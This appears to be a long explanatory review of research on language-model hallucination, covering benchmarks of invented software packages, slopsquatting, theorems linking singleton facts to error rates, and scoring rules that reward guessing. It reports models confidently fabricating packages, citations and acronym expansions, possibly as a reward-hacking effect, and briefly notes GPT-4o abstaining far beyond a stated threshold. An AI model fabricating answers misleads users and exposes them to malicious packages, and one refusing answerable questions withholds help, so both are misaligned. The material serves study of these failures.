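In their September 2026 code benchmark, Dasu and colleagues compared impossible requests with requests for things that merely don't exist. They wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy and 91 solvable controls that differed from them by a small edit. Some requests asked for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package, header file or language feature that nobody has published. A third group included misspelled package names.

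The team ran 17 models with publicly downloadable weights, ranging in size from 6.7 to 671 billion weights. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers using a note that explained why each request was impossible, and its outcome labels matched human labels for 94% of 138 answers. Across the impossible requests, 54% of answers were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The other 15% were sound answers that didn't refuse, such as code that corrected a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 control requests, so they weren't refusing out of general caution.

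The share of requests that drew a hallucination depended on both the size of the model and the kind of request:

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion weights | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% |

For made-up JavaScript and Rust packages alone, the group of largest models still had a rate of 85%. The groups differ in more than size, because the team ran models with up to 32 billion weights in a compressed form. Two models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, give a closer comparison. Their rates on theoretical impossibilities were 30% and 26%, and their rates on packages and features were about the same, at 79% and 80%.

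A likely reason is that textbooks and lecture notes explain what algorithms can't do, and larger models learn more of this material. But hardly anyone writes that a particular package doesn't exist. A model would have to detect that it has never learned the name, and learning about more real packages doesn't necessarily give it that ability.

One request, written as if by a developer short of time, asked for code that uses a package called dotenv-vault-lite to read a program's settings from a file. The package did not exist on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, but 16 of the 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, gave an installation command, a usage example, a list of configuration options and a version in TypeScript. It also sensibly advised keeping the file of secrets out of version control. The package's name resembles those of real packages, and most of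 the advice would suit a real one.

Models hallucinated on 14% of requests that misspelled the name of a real package, compared with 94% of requests for fictional npm packages. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse when a name looks suspicious and comply when it looks ordinary. The gap probably exaggerates how well models notice suspicious names, because misspellings are easier to handle. A model that is used to writing "requests" can correct a misspelling of it out of habit, but a fictional name has no real package to correct it to. PhantomBench offers weaker support for the same conclusion. Models hallucinated somewhat more often about names that were closer to a real one or more predictable as text, but the correlations were only about 0.2.

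The hallucination rate also varied with phrasing. It was 64% for requests framed as writing an example for internal documentation, 44% for those framed as a casual question, and 43% for those framed as coming from a learner. This looks like another form of presupposition, because a documentation task implies that someone has already chosen the package. But each request appeared in only one framing, so differences between the requests account for some of the gap. The 95% interval for the 21-point difference runs from 8 to 34 points.

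MiniMax-M3 stood out on requests about nonexistent packages and features, hallucinating on 31% of them. But it gave no answer to 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight solvable ones, because it used up its output allowance on reasoning.

### Package names that models invent unprompted

Models also invent package names when nobody has planted one. In April 2026, Churilov asked five models about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all answers contained at least one nonexistent package. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, close to the commercial models. The questions had been public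 since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates.

Accepting a planted name and inventing one are separate failures, and a model can be much more prone to one than the other. In the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. Models accepted planted names more often in JavaScript than in Python, but all five of Churilov's models invented a larger share of their Python packages than of their JavaScript ones.

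These names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and wait for a model to recommend it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Of those names, 54 were a single edit away from a registered package, so a model that can correct a user's misspelling can evidently still make a similar error itself.

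So far, few people seem to have registered such names. Churilov identified 2,282 names that didn't exist when the models wrote them, and about six months later 25 of them (1.1%) were in a registry. At least one had carried malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others, since he didn't inspect most of the packages' contents. His list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that period, and people registered those names no faster than the rest, although the test could have detected only a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

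An attacker could register the names for free, and Churilov estimates that running the models to find them would cost about $1,160. Checking the registry before installing a package catches a nonexistent name, but only until an attacker registers it. The check also misses answers that attach a fictional name to ordinary working code, which made up 18% of the hallucinations on nonexistent packages and features in the study by Dasu and colleagues.

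### Are made-up names an unfair test?

People don't often ask about things that don't exist, so these tests may reveal little about normal use. Wang and colleagues, who include PhantomBench co-author Gonen, raise a version of this objection. They list PhantomBench among the benchmarks in which false assumptions are much more common than in real life. When they labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations, about 13% contained a false assumption, and presumably only some of those involved a nonexistent thing. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and they expect a higher share in fields such as medicine and law, where lay users know less.

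The objection is right that a rate of 33.4% on made-up names doesn't mean a third of ordinary answers are fabricated. The rate describes what models do when they have learned nothing about the subject of a question, and how often they get such questions depends on who is asking and about what. Churilov's rates are closer to everyday use, but they also depend on the source of the questions. About 2% to 3% of package mentions were invented names when the questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and about 5% were when a language model wrote the questions.

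People can also ask about things that don't exist without meaning to test the model. A developer who gets the name of an invented package from one model may ask another how to configure it, and that question assumes the package exists.

The best evidence that these tests matter beyond made-up names comes from real but rare names. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on made-up names and on names that appear no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, the two rates had a correlation of 0.78. For common names, which appear at least 500 times, the correlation with made-up names was only 0.31. Models also abstained in similar ways on made-up and rare names. With common names, they more often accepted that the thing existed and declined only to give the detail requested, for example because a concept has no particular place of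 origin. This may partly explain the weaker correlation.

So if a model or a prompt's phrasing leads to more descriptions of made-up names, it will probably also lead to more answers about rare real ones, which few people working in a technical field can avoid. This makes PhantomBench useful for comparing models before using them in a specialised field. However, the correlation only covers how often models answer, not whether their answers are right. Any description of the made-up Methods in Intelligent Human must be false, but a model asked about a real conference with ten mentions in its training data may have learned the answer.

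## Rare facts and the limits of learning from text

A made-up name appears nowhere in a model's training data, while a real but obscure name may appear there many times, once or not at all. The model's chance of answering correctly about a real name depends heavily on how often it appears. Theorists have used the facts that appear exactly once in a corpus to estimate how many false statements a model will produce after pretraining.

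### Facts that follow no pattern

An arbitrary fact can't be worked out from other facts. A birthday is arbitrary, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. It contrasts such facts with systematic ones, such as 572 being less than 120,523. A model that has learned how numbers work can get that right without having read it.

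Many acronyms look arbitrary in this sense. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai at MIT, describes Claude Sonnet 4's answers when someone asked it what PGGB stands for. They included the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which doesn't fit the letters, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits them but doesn't exist. A model can learn enough rules of English grammar from examples to produce a well-formed name, but no rule leads to the right one.

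### What facts seen once reveal

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of statements of that kind. It is useful because of an idea that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

The singleton rate of a corpus, which is the share of its statements whose fact appears only once, estimates how likely the next statement from the same source is to contain a new fact. If one statement is removed from the corpus, its fact is new to the rest only if it appeared nowhere else. Repeating this test for every statement therefore gives the singleton rate as the share that turns out to be new. So if the singleton rate is 20%, about 20% of further statements from the source should contain facts that the corpus lacks, a share that statisticians call the missing mass.

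The estimate is more accurate for larger corpora. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use, it is, with 95% confidence, within about 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 statements and within about half a point for a million.

Collecting more text doesn't necessarily eliminate singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that when a few things are very common and most are rare, a roughly constant share of them often appears only once, however large the dataset becomes. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

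### Why a calibrated model must fabricate

Kalai and Vempala prove that a base model will produce false statements even under ideal conditions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each training document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
2. Plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
3. The training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.
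4. The model is calibrated. If someone groups statements by the probability that the model gives them, each group makes up the same share of the model's output as of the source text.

By the Good-Turing estimate, the share of the source text made up of facts missing from the training data is about equal to the singleton rate. About the same share of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements absent from that data. Nearly all possible statements of this kind are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of those it produces are false.

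As an example of the second step, suppose a model gives each of 200 million unseen statements about acronyms a probability of one in a billion. Together they make up 20% of its output. If they also make up 20% of the source text, the model is calibrated for this group. But if each acronym has 1,250 plausible expansions and only one is correct, only 160,000 of the 200 million statements are true, and the source text contains only those. The model spreads its 20% evenly over all 200 million, so 99.9% of the statements it produces from this group are false.

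The hallucination rate is the share of all generated statements that are false. Under the theorem, it is at least the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration and two correction terms. One correction shrinks as the ratio of falsehoods to facts grows, and the other shrinks as the corpus grows. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate, so proving a much higher minimum would require more assumptions.

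### From generating to classifying

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends the argument to other kinds of errors, and to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It compares generating text with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The examiner counts a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The main inequality is:

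err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "Is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It takes all the statements above the threshold and compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training distribution.

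The proof considers the two ways to fail the test. In the first, the model gives an error a probability above the threshold. It then generates that error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test, because random errors make up only half of the test.

Second, the model may give valid statements probabilities below the threshold. Suppose these statements make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, statements below the threshold must also make up 20% of the model's output. Valid statements can account for very little of that 20%, at most |V|/|E| of the total output, because each one has such a low probability, and the rest must be errors.

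Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. Pretraining lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to real text. If the statements above the threshold had too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss. δ is zero when no such adjustment lowers the loss. This reasoning concerns the loss on new text from the same source, not only on text the model has already seen.

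The distinction matters for a model that only recites its training data. Such a model makes no errors, but it gives no probability to valid statements it hasn't seen. If these make up 20% of the source, the model fails 10% of the test, and δ is 20%. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of about zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

The inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues consider a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. If the text is "She lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. When "She" and "He" are equally common, it gets at least half of these sentences wrong, although the pattern is simple.

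### A worked example with 1,000 acronyms

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements that each expand a niche acronym, and 200 of them expand an acronym that appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern acronyms missing from the corpus. The model can't tell right expansions from wrong ones for these acronyms, so it gets about half of the test items about them wrong, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling this error rate gives 20%. If each acronym has 1,249 wrong expansions and two valid answers (the right expansion and "I don't know"), the next term subtracts only 0.16 percentage points. With δ at zero, the model should give false expansions at least 19.8% of the time.

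That calculation treats the Good-Turing estimate as exact. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a version that allows for chance and holds with 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements, and E_min is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For 1,000 statements, the term containing N is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same singleton rate, a million statements would guarantee an error rate of at least 8%, and 100 million would guarantee at least 18.4%. The average error rate over many corpora of 1,000 statements would still be close to 20%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that rate for any one of them.

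The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the total number of statements, not by the number of different acronyms. If the corpus had 1,000 different acronyms, with 200 appearing once and 800 appearing ten times each, it would contain 8,200 statements and the singleton rate would be 2.4%, not 20%.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the model will get the 200 singletons wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every expansion in the corpus, including those that appear only once, and comes close to the theoretical minimum error rate. All its errors concern acronyms missing from the corpus. The number of singletons only indicates how common those missing acronyms are.

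The theorem weights each question by how often it comes up in the training distribution, so a common acronym counts for much more than a rare one. A specialist who mostly asks about rare acronyms should therefore expect a rate of false answers above 20%.

### Facts seen only a few times

Real models often fail to learn a fact from a single mention, so they make more errors than the theoretical minimum. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. When the team removed some of these documents and retrained a model, it did worse on the affected questions, which suggests that the documents themselves improved accuracy.

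The other study, *When Not to Trust Language Models* by Mallen and colleagues, introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. The study measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Models did worse on less popular subjects, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Current models have learned far more facts than the ones in these studies, so the old accuracy figures no longer apply, but a bigger model still can't recall something its corpus never stated.

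Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory more directly by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this share to be lower than the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

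Small models from the T5 and GPT-2 families were trained on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

The theory also predicts that making a model less calibrated can reduce hallucination. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training biographies ten times each near the end of training. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, the share of false biographies fell by roughly 40%. Late repetition increased hallucination in the GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of most current chat models. Early repetition reduced hallucination in these models, but only by 8% to 10%.

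This method probably wouldn't help much with a question about a particular acronym. The hallucination figures come from biographies the models wrote without being asked about anyone in particular, so a model can improve its score by writing more often about people it has seen repeatedly. When the researchers asked the smallest T5 model to complete specific facts, its accuracy after the intervention settled at about the same level as before.

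### How arbitrary is an acronym expansion?

Guessing what an unfamiliar acronym stands for is easier than guessing a stranger's birthday, because there are clues. The acronym gives the initials of its expansion, and the subject of the conversation narrows the choice further. In networking, for example, P often stands for "protocol".

The initials alone don't weaken the argument much. If 1,250 plausible expansions fit them and all are equally likely, a guess is still almost always wrong, and the version of the theorem for arbitrary facts applies. The 2024 version is weaker here because its correction for the number of falsehoods is much larger. At 99% confidence, it subtracts about 24 percentage points, more than the whole singleton rate in the example.

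The bigger problem is that some expansions are much more likely than others. Suppose the context gives one expansion a 30% chance of being right and spreads the other 70% thinly over the rest. A model that always chose that expansion would be right 30% of the time. But a model that samples answers in proportion to their probability would choose it only 30% of the time and be right in 30% of those cases, or about 9% overall. So a sampling model can be wrong about nine times in ten even when it has partial knowledge of the field.

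In that case, neither version of the theorem for arbitrary facts gives a useful minimum. The general inequality still holds, because it doesn't assume that the facts are arbitrary. But the singleton rate can no longer stand in for the model's error on the "Is it valid?" test, so someone would have to measure that error directly.

The assumption that documents are independent also fits acronyms poorly. A manual may define an acronym once, on its first page, and then use it 50 times, while ten copies of the manual would make the definition look common. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real text is messier than their model, and that some of the differences, such as having several facts in one document, could lower the minimum hallucination rate.

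The paper's theory doesn't explain every kind of invention. Most published articles are mentioned in many places, such as reference lists, CVs and indexes, so the theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent references to them. The paper suggests limited model capacity as another possible cause. Similarly, a false expansion of an acronym like MCP is the kind of error the theorem predicts if the model's training data ended before anyone wrote about the Model Context Protocol, but it needs another explanation if the data includes hundreds of pages about the protocol.

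### Two meanings of calibration

When people call a model calibrated, they usually mean that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. In the theorems, calibrated instead means that the model generates certain groups of statements about as often as they occur in the source text.

A model can be calibrated in the theorems' sense and still mislead its users. In the example with 200 million unseen statements, the model gives each invented expansion an appropriately small probability. But the software picks one of them and shows it to the user without any sign that 1,249 others were just as likely. If the model added that its answer had about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being right, it would be calibrated in the everyday sense too. So these results don't show that a model with accurate confidence has to make things up.

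Calibration as the theorems define it is also a weak standard. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing.

The evidence that real base models meet this standard is indirect. Both papers reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning (training with rewards). But Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which would be impractical to measure for many models because the same fact can be worded in so many ways.

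### What changes when the model can abstain

The 2024 theorem doesn't cover abstention, but the 2025 version counts "I don't know" as a valid answer to every question. The minimum error rate remains, because a calibrated base model abstains only as often as people do in its training text. If people in that text answer a certain question 99% of the time and admit ignorance 1% of the time, the model should do the same, even if it has never seen the answer.

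People rarely publish that they don't know what an acronym means, so a base model's training text contains many confident expansions and few admissions of ignorance. The model learns this proportion. If it abstained whenever it lacked the answer, it would make fewer errors but match the text less well, and δ would rise. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have a δ close to 1.

How the software chooses an answer can also matter. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 1% and the other 99% is spread evenly over 1,250 expansions. Each expansion then has a probability of about 0.08%, so the most likely complete answer is "I don't know". But if the expansions are split evenly among 50 first words, each of those words has a probability of about 2%. Software that always picks the most likely next word will therefore start an expansion and fabricate an answer. This calculation is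 idealised, because real expansions aren't equally likely and people admit ignorance in many ways.

Post-training doesn't have to preserve the proportions of the training text. In a talk on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened because of how developers score answers.

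### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely, whatever its design or training data. In their setting, a computable function determines the one correct output for each input, and a model hallucinates if it gives any other output.

The proof starts with a list of models that a computer program could generate, which can include every model that answers within a practical amount of time, and a list of all possible inputs. It defines the correct answer to the first input as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second input as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A stronger version makes each correct answer differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so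 every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

This shows that no model could be right about everything in every possible world. It has little bearing on acronyms, because their real meanings don't depend on what models answer, and a program could store any finite list of them in a table.

A model can also be wrong about infinitely many inputs without being wrong often. A model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but few users would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, even in a setting where the result of Xu and colleagues holds. But for niche acronyms, there usually isn't enough data for this result to help.

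A third line of research concerns how much a model can say without making errors. Kalai and colleagues summarise a result by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) that, for many kinds of language, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Acronyms offer a loose analogy: a model that gives only expansions it has seen can avoid inventing any, but it will never produce a correct one that it hasn't seen.

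These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, which says hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The paper describes a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

This program is consistent with all the theorems. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, it hallucinates on almost every question, because "I don't know" is usually not the one correct output. In Kalavasis and colleagues' terms, it avoids invalid outputs by giving up most valid ones. The minimum error rate for base models does not apply to it because it is badly miscalibrated in the theorems' sense. Whether hallucination is inevitable therefore depends on whether abstaining counts as an error and on how much the model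 must be able to answer.

Unlike a language model, the program can also check whether a question is in its database. To abstain on the right questions, a language model needs some other way to tell the acronyms it has learned from those it hasn't.

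## When scoring rewards a guess

Post-training has not stopped models from guessing. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chat assistants about the acronym PGGB. All three gave wrong expansions, and none said it didn't know (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

The paper revises the team's 2025 preprint. Its argument about scoring has three premises and a conclusion:

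1. Most influential benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.
2. Under that rule, a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and on average it scores better if it has any chance of being right.
3. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and the models they release.
4. Models therefore learn to guess when they don't know.

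### What a guess gains

The second premise is that a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while an abstention earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of being right.

The gain from guessing can be tiny, however. A blind guess on a four-option question earns a quarter of a point on average. If an acronym has 1,250 equally plausible expansions, a blind guess earns an average of 0.0008 points, or less than one point per thousand questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for open ones. Accuracy scoring therefore offers little reward for inventing an expansion when the model has no information about the acronym. But it doesn't penalize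 the guess either, and pretraining has already trained the model to answer. The reward for guessing is larger when the model has enough information to narrow the choice.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
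| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

Without instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt tells both models to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining rather than knowing less.

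### A rule that can favour abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering when its chance of being right exceeds t and abstaining when that chance is lower.

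For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about what an acronym stands for:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. For a blind guess among 1,250 expansions, even a penalty of a thousandth of a point for a wrong answer makes abstaining the better choice.

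An examiner can get the same decisions by giving t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a model with a 60% chance of being right would choose between an expected 0.6 points for answering and a certain 0.75 for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. It also points out that the rule gives the model an incentive but no information about its true chance of success. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that believes it is 60% likely to be right, but is right only 30% of the time, will answer at t = 0.5 and lose 0.4 points per question on average.

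### How benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To support the first premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for abstaining:

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and BIG-Bench Hard, which use multiple-choice questions or require an exact match
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which compare the final answer with a reference
- IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions
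- SWE-bench, which runs tests on a software fix
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly fabricated answer.

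The survey supports the premise for headline scores, but the sample is small and leans towards reasoning, mathematics and code. Few of these tests cover the meanings of obscure names. The argument therefore also depends on guessing habits carrying over from one kind of task to another, which the survey can't show.

Kalai and colleagues don't think more hallucination benchmarks will solve the problem, because the main benchmarks would still reward guessing. They propose changing those benchmarks and telling the model the confidence threshold and the scoring in the prompt. Their suggested instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident". The 2026 paper calls questions with such instructions "open rubric".

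Stating the threshold matters because some errors do more harm than others. Inventing the weight limit of a lift, for example, does more harm than inventing an acronym's expansion. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a model that often declines to answer does best when the penalty is high, and one that usually guesses does best when it is low. A single model could do well in both cases if the penalty were stated, because it could adjust how often it answers.

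The team tested this idea with a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

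Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself. When the team applied the same penalty without announcing it, the method still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The announcement's effect is clearest without the method, where it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

A few evaluations now penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, where the "net score" adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark behind the Supabase example, also subtracts points for errors. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't penalise wrong answers, since a model could get every question wrong and still have a perfect calibration score by stating 0% confidence each time.

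In September 2026, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* still listed the older benchmarks MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K as giving no credit for declining to answer.

### Benchmark scores or preference ratings?

The third premise is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's summary of their work that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. They claim that scores influence what developers build and release, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to test this. A company can also release a model that often abstains while accuracy scores still dominate, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini.

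Training rewards affect a model more directly. Many developers use reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) points out that guessing is never worse than abstaining under this reward either. A developer could therefore teach a model to guess without ever looking at a leaderboard.

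Developers also train models on preference ratings, in which people or other models judge which of two answers is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their choices inherits this bias. A rater who doesn't check the facts may well prefer an explanation of Multi-Client Persistence to an answer that admits the model doesn't recognise MCP.

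Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for this effect in invented references. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Naboulsi also built a preference model based only on surface features of citations, not on whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more sources.

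This shows that a careless rater would reward the behaviour, but not that such ratings caused it. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the reward during training, which the study didn't do.

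Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared training stages in four families of small open models. During preference training, the models' average overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points, while their accuracy hardly changed. But their scores improved in the same stage on a separate test that stated a penalty for errors. Preference training can apparently make a model more overconfident without worsening its decisions about when to answer.

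Benchmark scores, checkable rewards and preference ratings can all favour a guess, and no experiment has yet separated their effects. If the rewards used in training matter most, changing the leaderboards would help only to the extent that developers changed those rewards too.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

An open rubric can measure good judgement only if models respond to it. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But without the double-checking method, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

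In other experiments, models responded less to penalties for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and stated a penalty for wrong answers that ranged from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

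Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that abstention barely changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. They then overrode the models' own decisions by applying the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The scores support this only weakly, because all ten models remained below zero, the score for always abstaining. Much of the gain may have come from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing them well.

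The type of question may explain part of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, whereas most questions in the other two studies require reasoning. A model may be less likely to abstain after it has worked out a solution. The studies also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

Moon's experiment shows how easily the effect of a prompt's wording can be mistaken for a response to its scoring rule. The main test used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to a stricter 0.9 reduced abstention by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

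An abstention rate of 91% had little room to rise. But four other models given the same line abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and the stricter threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Moon also tested whether the models' difficulty was in estimating their chance of being right. The prompt showed a model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.037. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions changed by only 3.4 points. Applying a threshold to a supplied probability is evidently easier for it than applying one to its own knowledge.

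Models can also abstain too much. Moon cites a result from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a 10% confidence threshold. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model following the instruction would never have abstained.

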